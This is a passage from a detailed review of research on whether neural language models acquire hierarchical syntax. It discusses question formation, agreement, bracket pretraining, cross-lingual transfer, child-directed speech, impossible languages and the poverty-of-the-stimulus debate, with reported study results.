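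The estimate is rough, and the sample adds little support. At the same rate, 13 pairs would include only about 0.06 disambiguating ones, so finding none is unsurprising. The search also covered only questions that appeared next to their statements. Frank and Mathis objected to earlier experiments that a question on its own does not show which statement it corresponds to, but it does show what English questions look like. A model that has learned this from pretraining has much less to learn in fine-tuning. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen sentences with the same structures as the test questions.

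Their best evidence against simple recall comes from German. They fine-tuned mT5 on English questions and on German sentences to copy, then asked it to form German questions. When the subject had a relative clause, the model almost always put the correct auxiliary at the front but almost never removed it from its original place. With passives, the model moved the correct noun to the front and then followed the English procedure, leaving the noun in the wrong grammatical case and inserting the English words *was* and *by*.

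A model reproducing German sentence patterns from its pretraining text should not have made these mistakes. The model seems instead to have learned a series of steps from the English examples and applied them to the right parts of the German sentence. The mistakes don't show how it learned to identify those parts, which it could have done from disambiguating German sentences.

### Training on brackets first

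Strings of brackets contain no English, so if training on them helps a model with English, the benefit can't be knowledge of English sentences. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained transformers briefly on artificial languages before pretraining them on web text. They compared four languages:

| Language | Example | What a network must track |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | How many brackets are open |
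| Several types, properly nested | ([{}]) | Which bracket opened most recently |
| Several types, allowed to cross | ([{])} | How many of each type are open |
| Copying | 123123 | The whole first half |

The researchers expected earlier training on a language to help if the language was hierarchical and transformers could learn it in a way that also worked for longer strings. Theoretical work suggests that transformers can reliably learn counting that works for longer strings. Counting is enough when brackets of different types may cross, but not when they have to nest, because the network must then match each closing bracket to a particular opening one.

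As predicted, training first on crossing brackets reduced the error on web text the most. A transformer with a billion weights reached the same error with 33% less training data in total, 1.10 billion words or word pieces instead of 1.63 billion. The amount of bracket training had to be small, because too much made models learn English less well afterwards. Training on random strings also had this effect. Strings that only imitated the frequencies of short bracket sequences helped less than real bracket strings, which suggests that the matching of brackets contributed to the benefit.

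Hu and colleagues also pruned a model after its bracket training, keeping the half of its attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the model did better with only those heads than with a random half, so it was still using parts it had developed for brackets.

The effect on grammar was small. In a model with 160 million weights, accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences rose from 71.0% to 71.8% after training on crossing brackets, and to 71.4% after training on the copying language, which has no nesting. Differences this small are within the variation between runs. Hu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on an ambiguous task, so their results show that bracket training makes English faster to learn, but not that it leads a model to choose the hierarchical rule.

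### From one language to another

The most direct test of a general bias would give a model evidence for the hierarchical rule in one language and none in another. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this experiment with the filtered Wikipedia text described earlier, which essentially fits both agreement rules.

In one study, researchers first trained small transformers on 50 million words or word pieces of English, German, Russian or Japanese. In one version, all of this text was ambiguous between the linear and hierarchical rules. In the other, half of it came from sentences that favour the hierarchical rule, with nouns between the subject and the verb and with embedded clauses. Both versions then trained on the same amount of ambiguous English. In this second stage, the researchers froze the network's layers and updated only its word representations. Any difference between the two versions must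 therefore come from the evidence in the first language.

The main test was CLAMS, a set of constructed sentence pairs in which the model should assign a higher probability to the sentence with the correct verb. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| First language | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | 5.45 |
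| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | 1.68 |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | 1.04 |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | 0.53 |

The models with the largest gain had already seen disambiguating English in the first stage, so their gain doesn't show transfer between languages. The German gain, which is under two points, is a better measure of a bias that carries over. In the statistical analysis, German evidence raised the odds of a correct answer by about 13%, and the plausible range for this effect only just excluded zero. The ranges for Russian and Japanese included zero. On a second test, with only 130 sentence pairs from natural text, English evidence brought a gain of 8.53 points, but scores fell by 2.54 points after German evidence. No foreign language had an effect distinguishable from zero on this test.

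Even these small gains depended on shared vocabulary. A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. German and English share many tokens. The researchers repeated the experiment after renumbering the tokens of the second-stage text so that the two stages shared either 1,000 tokens or none.

| First language | Gain, all common tokens shared | Gain, 1,000 shared | Gain, none shared |
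|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

With no shared tokens, none of the gains was distinguishable from zero. The English row is the most striking, because the two stages had the same grammar and differed only in the numbers that stood for the words. If the first stage had taught the network a general rule about subjects and verbs, the network should have been able to apply it to the renumbered words. Sharing a thousand tokens was enough to restore the effect, though in the English experiment those tokens made up about 60% of the text.

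These results suggest that much of what a model gains from pretraining is tied to particular words. But freezing the layers may exaggerate this. With new token numbers, the network had to learn every word's representation from scratch and fit it to layers that could no longer change. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that their findings do not extend directly to ordinary multilingual training, in which all the weights change together. Their models were also small and had seen far less text in both languages than mT5, which fronted the right auxiliary in German.

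### Rules inferred from a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested this in ten models from OpenAI's GPT series, Google's PaLM family and Meta's Llama 2 family. Each was given eight examples of question formation or tense reinflection that fitted both rules, then tested on sentences where the rules differ. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

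Eight of the ten models learned to transform sentences of the familiar kind, but their accuracy on the disambiguating sentences varied widely. Model size did not explain the differences. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, did better than PaLM, with 540 billion, and CodeLlama, with 34 billion, did much better than Llama 2 on questions.

Training on computer code was a better predictor. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 with much more training on code, and the strongest model in the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series was code-davinci-002, which had also trained on a lot of code. Programs are full of nested structures, so code might help for the same reason as brackets. But CodeLlama also had extra training on following instructions, and OpenAI had published few details about its models, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of code. A GPT-3.5 model trained with reinforcement learning from human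 feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training, generalised worse than a related model that had learned from human demonstrations. This comparison needs the same caution, and Mueller and colleagues call the result preliminary.

When models formed questions incorrectly, they usually fronted whichever auxiliary was not negative, rather than following the linear rule. Given *The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak*, such a model begins the question with *Has*, and it would do the same if the two auxiliaries changed places. Half of the auxiliaries in the prompt's examples were negative, so the examples didn't support this rule. The researchers suggest that models followed it because English questions rarely begin with a negative auxiliary. A model that always followed it would score about 50% on the generalisation set, which could easily be mistaken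 for a mixture of the linear and hierarchical rules. In tense reinflection, by contrast, most errors followed the linear rule, though every model made verbs agree with their subjects more often than not.

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include reasoning and the model writes out its own before answering. One version described the sentence's subject, verb and other parts in words, and another stored them as variables in a short program. On questions, the reasoning tended to raise accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence without improving it on the disambiguating ones. On tense reinflection, the verbal version lowered accuracy on both, while the program version lowered it only on the disambiguating sentences. A prompt chosen for its accuracy on familiar sentences could therefore generalise worse than another prompt.

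### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Pretraining does not prevent a model from adopting a shortcut that its fine-tuning data supports. The best-known test of this is HANS, which R. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen introduced in 2019. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other, then test it on HANS's trickier pairs, like the doctor and president example in the previous section. Models such as BERT often got these pairs wrong, even though BERT's internal representations contain plenty of information about sentence structure.

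The outcome also depends on chance. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen fine-tuned many copies of BERT on the same data with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test pairs but differed greatly on HANS. All of them started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining had not determined which strategy they would learn.

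Mueller and colleagues tested their ten models on HANS, putting eight MNLI pairs in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The table shows three of the models' accuracy, without chain of thought, on pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

| First sentence | Second sentence | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | The actor was paid by the doctor. | 94% | 99% | 78% |
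| The actor near the doctor danced. | The doctor danced. | 48% | 78% | 36% |
| If the artist slept, the doctor ran. | The artist slept. | 49% | 27% | 3% |

Each row gives one example of a type, and the scores come from 100 pairs of that type. The second row resembles the agreement task, because *doctor* is the nearest noun to *danced* but *actor* is the verb's subject. GPT-4 wrongly accepted about half of these pairs. That doesn't prove that it misread them, since a model can identify the subject correctly and still answer based on shared words.

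Having the models write out an analysis of each sentence first did not solve the problem either. It lowered accuracy on pairs like these for eight of the ten models. The accuracy of GPT-3.5's text-davinci-002 fell from 91% to 57% on these pairs, but rose from 72% to 97% on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first and the shortcut gives the right answer.

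## Do models learn the rule from as much language as a child hears?

Networks trained on roughly as much English as a young child hears mostly do not learn the hierarchical rule for forming questions. When the subject has a relative clause, they have either done little better than guessing or leaned towards the linear rule. The models that nearly always fronted the right auxiliary were pretrained on billions of words. Yang and colleagues estimate that children hear 10 to 50 million words by age five, and by then most children form these questions correctly.

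### The argument and its critics

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is meant to explain how children learn the rule. It has four premises and a conclusion, and different critics reject different parts of it.

1. *Children come to know that the auxiliary at the front of a question belongs to the main clause.* Some critics, such as Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud, try to explain something smaller, namely how a learner could tell good questions from bad ones.
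2. *Children hear almost nothing that distinguishes this rule from its rivals.* Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed this in 2002.
3. *Children learn the rule anyway.* Ben Ambridge and colleagues qualified this in 2008, when they found that children occasionally make errors that fit the linear rule.
4. *A learner with only general-purpose abilities could not reliably find the rule in what children hear.* Perfors and colleagues deny this on the strength of their Bayesian comparison of grammars, as did Lewis and Elman with their early network.
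5. *So children have an inborn bias that is specific to language.* Futrell and Mahowald accept that learners need biases, and that some may be inborn, but not that these must be narrowly linguistic.

Neural networks matter to this debate because nobody built grammar into them. If one learned the hierarchical rule from the language a child hears, that would show that a general-purpose learner can do so.

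### How rare is the evidence?

A child who hears *Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?* or *How could anyone that was awake not hear that?* has direct evidence against the linear rule. As Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues note in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Pullum and Scholz found such sentences in the Wall Street Journal, in literature and arguably in speech to children. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that these sentences make up less than 0.1% of the sentences children hear, which they considered too few to learn from.

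Yang and colleagues used an automatic parser to search a corpus of 100 million words and removed about 25,000 sentences (0.22%) as possible direct evidence. But they deliberately searched broadly, so they also removed sentences that were not evidence, and their corpus includes books and film subtitles as well as speech to children.

It is hard to say how rare disambiguating examples can be before there are too few to learn the rule from. Ten million words of such text contain about 1.4 million sentences, so even a rate of 0.1% would supply 1,400 examples. In Mulligan and colleagues' experiments, a thousand disambiguating questions were enough for small networks to reach about 90% first-word accuracy, but those networks had only a small artificial language to learn. Whether 1,400 would be enough for a child depends on how the child learns from them.

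### What children do

The main evidence from children comes from Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, who in 1987 got them to ask questions of the critical type. According to figures Yang and colleagues collected, children aged 3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months produced the right question 38% of the time, and those aged 4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months did so 80% of the time.

The younger children's errors usually fitted a hierarchical rule, as Yedetore and colleagues explain, so their low score does not mean that they followed the linear rule. A typical error puts the main auxiliary at the front but also leaves it in its old place, as in *Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?* Ambridge and colleagues found errors showing that children are not perfectly consistent, but errors that fit the linear rule are very rare.

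*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski, Yankama and Chomsky, 2011) argues that critics have underestimated what children learn, and that a theory must explain how speakers know which meanings a question can have. *Can eagles that fly eat?* means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It can't mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that would be a sensible question. Speakers follow the rule even when the resulting meaning is strange. The sensible reading of *Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?* would be about a hiker who was lost, but English speakers understand it as asking whether a hiker who lost was kept walking in circles.

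A program that only sorts word strings into good and bad has learned none of this. Clark and Eyraud's program assumes that if two phrases can replace each other in one sentence, they can do so in every sentence. Berwick and colleagues object that this assumption makes the program accept bad strings. It would infer from *eagles eat* and *eagles eat apples* that *eat* and *eat apples* are interchangeable, and then accept *eagles eat apples apples*. Berwick and colleagues also argue, against Perfors and colleagues, that a learner could know how to group a sentence's words into phrases and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary to the front.

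They compare children to honeybees. In one experiment, young bees had foraged only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first heavily overcast morning they still found the food, and their dances gave its direction correctly relative to the morning sun, which they had never seen. The bees must have relied on something that their experience didn't supply. The comparison shows that such inborn knowledge exists in nature, but not that children need it to learn how to form English questions. A child who can often guess what a speaker means also has evidence about meanings that a program given only strings lacks.

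### Networks trained on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues trained ten copies each of an LSTM and a transformer on transcripts of what adults said to North American children, leaving out the children's own words. The training text had about 8.5 million words, slightly below the range of 10 to 33 million that American children hear by age three. Its sentences average five words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia. Both types of network predicted new speech better than a 5-gram model did, and they did well on many tests of other grammatical patterns.

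In the first experiment, the networks learned only to predict the next word. The researchers then started from statements like *The dog who has seen a boy did try* and checked which of six possible questions each network found most probable:

| Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary missing from its old place | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Main | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| Main | Neither | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
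| Main | First | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| First | First | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| First | Main | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| First | Neither | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

The correct question, in the top row, was the second-rarest choice. The networks most often chose *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?* Children with a hierarchical rule would be expected to produce only the questions in the top two rows, which together made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers'. Picking at random would give 33%.

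The networks' preferred question differs from the correct one only in its first word, which is *has* instead of *did*. *Has* would need *tried* at the end, but the question ends in *try*, which goes with *did*, so the networks were failing to connect the first word with the main verb across the relative clause. The linear rule wouldn't produce this question either, because it would move *has* out of the relative clause.

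The second experiment used the transformation task. The researchers took 10,870 yes/no questions from the transcripts, worked out the statement corresponding to each, and trained the networks to predict both in sequence. On new questions from the transcripts, the networks almost always got the first word right. When the subject of the statement contained a relative clause, both types of network were closer to the linear rule than to the hierarchical one. Training on all the transcripts beforehand made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

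However, "linear" only roughly describes what the networks did. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they fronted whichever came first. With other pairs, they nearly always chose the same word regardless of its position, and with still others, they began the question with an auxiliary that wasn't in the statement.

The training objective can't explain the transformers' failure, because they were predicting the statement as well as the question, which is what helped Ahuja and colleagues' models. More likely, speech averaging five words a sentence can't contain many statements with a relative clause on the subject, which Qin and colleagues found to favour the hierarchical rule. This would also explain why Mueller and Linzen's networks, which had seen even less speech to children, did better after fine-tuning on the standard artificial set, which has many such statements. Nobody has tested this explanation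 directly.

Yedetore and colleagues conclude that predicting child-directed speech well is not enough to make a learner generalise as children do. Their results leave open whether another general-purpose learner could succeed. They doubt it, arguing that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available and would probably have found any clear evidence for the hierarchical rule. Their doubt is reasonable, but the same architecture can follow different rules depending on its depth and how long it trains, so one failed setup is weak evidence about transformers in general.

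### Four tests instead of one

Yang and colleagues built a broader test in 2026, called PoSH-Bench, from four grammatical patterns that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model should find the grammatical one more probable, so guessing gives 50%. For questions, the pairs set the hierarchical rule against the linear one, as in *Will the man who did read the book leave?* and *Did the man who read the book will leave?*

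They trained transformers from scratch on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In all but the largest set, about three quarters of the words were transcribed speech. The 100-million-word set corresponds to the amount of language a child has heard by early adolescence. In one version of the smaller sets they removed all the direct evidence they could find, and in another they kept it at its natural rate. They also trained models on Wikipedia for comparison. The table shows accuracy on questions, averaged over three seeds.

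| Training words | Child-like text, direct evidence removed | Child-like text, direct evidence kept | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.2% |
| 50 million | 53.8% | 54.1% | 58.7% |
| 100 million | – | 51.9% | 60.4% |

Most of these scores are statistically above chance, which is the basis for the claim that transformers can generalise from 10 million words without direct evidence. But a score of 55% shows only a weak grasp of the rule, and training on ten times as much text did not improve it. When direct evidence was kept in the training data, the score at 100 million words was indistinguishable from guessing. The models did slightly better on relative clauses like *who did read the book* than on those like *who the boy did see*, where accuracy at 100 million words was 48%.

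Removing the direct evidence made little difference, and where results differed, the models trained without it usually did better. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing these complex sentences made the rest of the text easier to learn from. They also write that child-like text worked better than Wikipedia for questions, but in their own scores Wikipedia did better at every size.

The pairs themselves are not too hard. GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on the questions. GPT-5.4 scored at least 96.8% on each kind of question when asked which sentence was grammatical.

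The models improved with more text on the other patterns, as the next table shows. Here all the models had the direct evidence.

| Ungrammatical example | Models, 10 million words | Models, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the man who read the book will leave? | 55.0% | 51.9% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |
| The boy said the girl likes himself. | 53.4% | 73.1% | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) |
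| What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 43.3% | 65.4% | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) |
| Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 69.8% | 94.3% | 67% (3) | 78% (4) |
| Who do you wanna laugh? | 64.9% | 92.1% | – | – |

The children's percentages can't be compared directly with the models'. The children had to produce sentences or act out their meaning, so 38% is not below chance for them, though it would be for a model choosing between two sentences. The direction of change can still be compared. Children improve quickly on questions within about two years, while the models do not improve at all.

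### Why the two studies sound different

Yedetore and colleagues report that networks trained on child-directed speech follow linear order, while the PoSH-Bench study reports that models generalise from surprisingly little text. Their results on questions differ less than these conclusions suggest. Part of the difference comes from which sentences the models could choose. Yedetore and colleagues' networks favoured *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?*, which has no counterpart in PoSH-Bench. A model with the same preference would have to choose between two sentences it ranked lower, and could choose the grammatical one without having learned the hierarchical rule. The transformation task also requires the network to connect a question with a particular statement, which the sentence pairs never do.

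The training text differs too. Only 4 million of the 10 million words in Yang and colleagues' smallest set come from transcripts of children's conversations, and the rest includes subtitles, telephone calls, stories and simplified encyclopedia articles. The amount of text probably matters least, because their models did no better on questions with 100 million words than with 10 million.

### Adding a bias

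If children bring a bias to the task, giving one to a model might close the gap. Yang and colleagues tried three, each with 10 million words of training text. One was the parser-guided attention described earlier. Another was a short period of training on crossing brackets, following Hu and colleagues. The third imitated a young child's limited memory by making distant words harder to attend to at first. It changes a model's attention to a word d places back to

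ordinary score − 0.6ᵗ × d,

where t counts the passes through the training text. A word ten places back loses 6 points when t is 1 but only 0.06 when t is 10, so the restriction fades as training goes on.

On three general tests of English grammar, parser-guided attention helped most, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and depended on the pattern. Parser-guided attention did best on questions, but only brackets combined with the memory limit helped with restrictions like the one on *What did Ruth who helped like the girl?* No single bias helped with everything, though the researchers tried only one version of each.

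### Languages that no child could learn

Another way to look for a human-like bias is to train models on languages that people supposedly could not learn. In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. Linguists often cite languages with word-counting rules as impossible, because no known language has such rules.

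Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English. In one version, a marker showing whether the verb is singular comes four words after the verb, and in the control version it comes immediately after:

He clean his very messy bookshelf S.

He clean S his very messy bookshelf.

Randomly shuffled English was much harder to learn than normal English. The counting rule made so little difference to the models' overall predictions that the researchers measured surprisal on the markers alone. Surprisal is −log p, the same quantity as the training penalty for a word. The models did learn to count, but the markers' surprisal was consistently lowest in the control language, so counting was harder for them to learn.

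In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Tim Hunter (2024) points out that this comparison is flawed because the control rule puts the marker right next to the verb, and a neighbouring word is easy to predict whatever the rule. A fair control would also separate the marker from the verb, but by a phrase rather than by a fixed number of words. For example, it could put the marker after the object, giving *He clean it S with a big red broom*, whereas the counting rule gives *He clean it with a big S red broom*. Without that control, the result may show only that the marker is harder to predict when it is farther from the verb.

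The advantage for real languages also shrinks when researchers look beyond English. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia in nine languages and on altered versions of each, including one with a marker three tokens after the verb. GPT-2 usually learned the altered language as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. However, they measured average prediction error over the whole text, which is not very sensitive to a rule that affects one marker per verb. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, also found that a word-counting rule hardly slowed GPT-2 on the larger of two datasets, but this result comes from a single run.

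Linguists also have no agreed list of impossible languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of such languages is arbitrary, because linguists lack a solid theory of what human grammar rules out.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show which rule a model learns from ambiguous data. Learning an impossible language shows that a model can follow a linear rule, but the model may still prefer a hierarchical rule when the data fits both. McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured network, for example, learned the linear question rule when its training examples required it, despite its hierarchical bias.

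### Word order without evidence

A study from August 2026 tests preferences more directly, using the order of words before a noun. English speakers say *two fluffy dogs*, not *fluffy two dogs*. This order puts the adjective closest to the noun, which matches how the meaning is built, since *fluffy* describes the dogs and *two* counts the fluffy dogs. People who learn an invented language from phrases with only one modifier tend to choose orders that follow this grouping when they have to combine two modifiers.

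Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave transformers a similar task. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and split every noun phrase that had more than one word like *those* or *two* before the noun, so that *those two dogs* would become *those dogs* and *two dogs*. The models had between 52 and 350 million weights, with five seeds for each size. The models preferred the human-like order in 70% to 76% of 150 test pairs, and the smallest did best.

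Differences in how strongly each kind of word is associated with nouns did not explain the models' preference. That preference was strongest for phrases like *those two dogs*, whereas people's is usually strongest when a word like *those* combines with an adjective. The result shows that a model can acquire a human-like preference without seeing the combinations it applies to, but not that the model would choose a hierarchical rule over a linear one. The models were also trained on Wikipedia, which differs from the language children hear.

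### What the results say about people

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from this evidence in an exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Futrell and Mahowald closed the exchange in April 2026 with their reply to commentaries on an earlier article.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models learn many impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the hard ones are simply random or more complex. Models also need far more text than children do. They say one would expect both facts of a learner without the human bias. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) concludes that models therefore provide no information about how children acquire language.

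Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible language in Kallini and colleagues' study was harder to learn than English, even if some were only slightly harder. They add that people can learn impossible languages too. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Defenders of an inborn grammar instead cite brain scans suggesting that people process the two kinds of language differently.

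Futrell and Mahowald take models to show that a learner's biases can be soft preferences instead of fixed limits, and that many of these biases may be useful for tasks besides language. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes using what is easy or hard for models to learn as a source of hypotheses about people. One candidate is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to stand close together. It may well make English easier to learn than shuffled English. But it is an unlikely source of the hierarchical rule, because in *My zebra by the yaks swims* the verb agrees with *zebra*, not with the closer noun *yaks*.

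The near-chance scores on questions fit Bowers and Mitchell's reading better, at least for standard networks that learn from text. But the scores don't show that whatever children have that these networks lack is specific to language. Children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and take part in conversations, and Yedetore and colleagues list these as possible sources of the missing evidence. Sight can't be essential, since blind children learn to speak.

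## What would show that a model has learned the hierarchical rule?

A high score on the generalisation set shows that a model isn't just fronting the first auxiliary, but it could also get that score by following another rule about word order. Better evidence comes from sentences on which those other rules also fail, from more than one task, and from experiments that change something inside the network and test whether its answers change as the hierarchical rule predicts. Some well-known results became less convincing once researchers worked out how the model was getting its answers.

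### Other rules that fit

Take the rule "front the first auxiliary that does not directly follow *who* or *that*". It fits all the standard training questions, because the main auxiliary there always follows a noun. Given *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, a learner with this rule passes over *doesn't* and correctly fronts *does*. Given *The man who the boy did see will leave*, it fronts *did*, which follows *boy*, and produces *Did the man who the boy see will leave?*

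*Who doesn't sing* is a subject relative, because *who* stands for the subject of *sing*. *Who the boy did see* is an object relative. McCoy and colleagues' grammar generates both kinds, so a learner that skips auxiliaries directly after *who* or *that* would not get a perfect score on the standard test. But researchers usually report one average. If two thirds of the test sentences had subject relatives, this learner would score about 67%, and it would seem to have learned the hierarchical rule but made some mistakes. Scoring the two kinds separately would reveal the shortcut, because the learner would get 100% on subject relatives and 0% on object relatives.

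Another rule does get a perfect score: "if *who* or *that* comes before the first auxiliary, front the second auxiliary; otherwise front the first". In the standard test sentences, the subject's relative clause contains exactly one auxiliary, so the second auxiliary is always the main clause's. The rule fails only when a relative clause contains another relative clause, and the standard set has no such sentences.

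Even that would not rule out a counting rule. The learner reads from left to right and keeps a count, adding one for each *who* or *that* and subtracting one for each auxiliary it passes. It fronts the first auxiliary it reaches when the count is zero. In *My walrus who does amuse the yaks that do sing doesn't move*, the count goes to 1 at *who*, 0 at *does*, 1 at *that* and 0 at *do*, so the learner fronts *doesn't*. Every relative clause in the artificial language begins with *who* or *that* and has one auxiliary, so counting gives the right answer for every sentence, however deeply nested, and no test in that language could distinguish it from the hierarchical rule. A transformer could realistically learn the counting rule, since the theory that Hu and colleagues relied on suggests that transformers are good at counting.

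Ordinary English does distinguish them, because it allows relative clauses without *who* or *that*. The table shows which auxiliary each rule fronts.

| Statement | Hierarchical rule | First auxiliary | Skip after *who* or *that* | Second if *who* or *that* comes first | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | does | doesn't | does | does | does |
| The man who the boy did see will leave. | will | did | did | will | will |
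| My walrus who does amuse the yaks that do sing doesn't move. | doesn't | does | doesn't | do | doesn't |
| The man the boy did see can explain. | can | did | did | did | did |

Yang and colleagues' question benchmark includes clauses like the one in the last row of the table, and none of the table's four word-order rules could produce GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on it. But a model can prefer a correct question for reasons unrelated to moving auxiliaries, and one such case misled researchers for several years.

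### Right answers from neighbouring words

In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained a bigram model on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children under two. None was a question whose subject had a relative clause. They then gave the model 100 pairs such as

Is the lady who is there eating?

Is the lady who there is eating?

The bigram model assigned the correct version a higher probability in 96 cases. Since a bigram model has no phrase structure, this seemed to show that children don't need it either.

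Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment with slightly different materials, got 87%, and looked for the source of the success. The model estimated the probability of each word from the word before it as

½ × (how often the second word follows the first) + ½ × (how common the second word is overall).

If a pair of words never occurred in training, only the second half of the formula contributes. Now compare *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* with *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?* They differ in three word pairs each. In the units Kam and colleagues use, the probabilities are:

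| Correct question | Probability | Incorrect question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| who is | 134.84 | who crying | 0.04 |
| is crying | 0.04 | crying is | 7.18 |
| crying hurt | 0.03 | is hurt | 0.03 |

When the values in each column are multiplied, those for *crying* and *hurt* cancel, leaving 134.84 against 7.18. The correct question therefore comes out about 19 times as probable, entirely because *who is* occurred in the training text and *crying is* did not.

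Of the model's 87 successes, 80 came from *who is* or *that is*. Those pairs occurred 35 times in the training text, in sentences like *Who is in there?* and *That is a rose*, but never in a relative clause. The model was succeeding because the words English uses to introduce relative clauses happen to include *who*, which is also used to ask questions, and *that*, which is also used to point at things.

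Kam and colleagues checked this by relabelling *who* and *that* wherever they introduced a relative clause, as if English had separate words for introducing relative clauses. They also tried other kinds of questions. A result was undecided when the model gave both versions the same probability.

| Test pairs | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Original kind, with relative *who* and *that* relabelled | 18% | 36% | 46% |
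| Object relatives, like *the wagon your sister is pushing* | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Questions with *does*, like *Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?* | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions, which front the main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

On object relatives, the model was right in 35 of the 50 pairs on which it had a preference, so it did not fail completely. But it was far from having a general ability to form questions.

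Berwick and colleagues ran the relabelling test on Reali and Christiansen's sentences, and accuracy fell less, from 96% to 69%. The accuracy of a trigram model, which uses the two preceding words, fell from 95% to 74%. This was hardly a separate test, because almost none of the three-word sequences in the test sentences had occurred in training, so the trigram model relied on word pairs and single words.

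Reali and Christiansen had also trained a simple recurrent network on the same speech with each word replaced by its part of speech. After *Is the boy who*, it predicted a verb such as *is* much more strongly than an adjective such as *hungry*. When Berwick and colleagues repeated this, the network's average outputs were 0.184 for a verb and 0.040 for an adjective. They point out that in the training text, pronouns came before verbs 2,504 times and before adjectives 250 times, so a table of such pairs would make much the same prediction. The result therefore gives no reason to think that the network used anything more than pairs, though it doesn't rule that out. The same is true of Lewis and Elman's network, which had to predict an auxiliary after *Is the bird that*.

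Scoring above chance on questions is weak evidence that a transformer has learned a structural rule. Yang and colleagues trained 5-gram models and neural networks, including transformers, on the same child-like text, with the direct evidence removed. The transformers scored above chance on questions, but the 5-gram models beat them at every training size, scoring 60.7%, 56.8% and 56.9% after 10, 30 and 50 million words. They did so even though a 5-gram model cannot relate the first word of a question like *Will the man who the boy did see leave?* to its last.

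### Test sets that give the answer away

A test that seems to separate the two rules can still contain a cue that makes the right answer easy. DuSell and Cotterell found one in the German passive task that Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2022. In this task, the linear rule moves the second noun to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the object. German articles change with a noun's role, so "the raven" is *den Raben* (accusative case) as an object and *dem Raben* (dative case) after one of the task's prepositions. The second noun is always an accusative object in the training data and always a dative noun after a preposition in the generalisation set. A network can therefore reject the second noun because it has the wrong article, without having learned how the phrases fit together.

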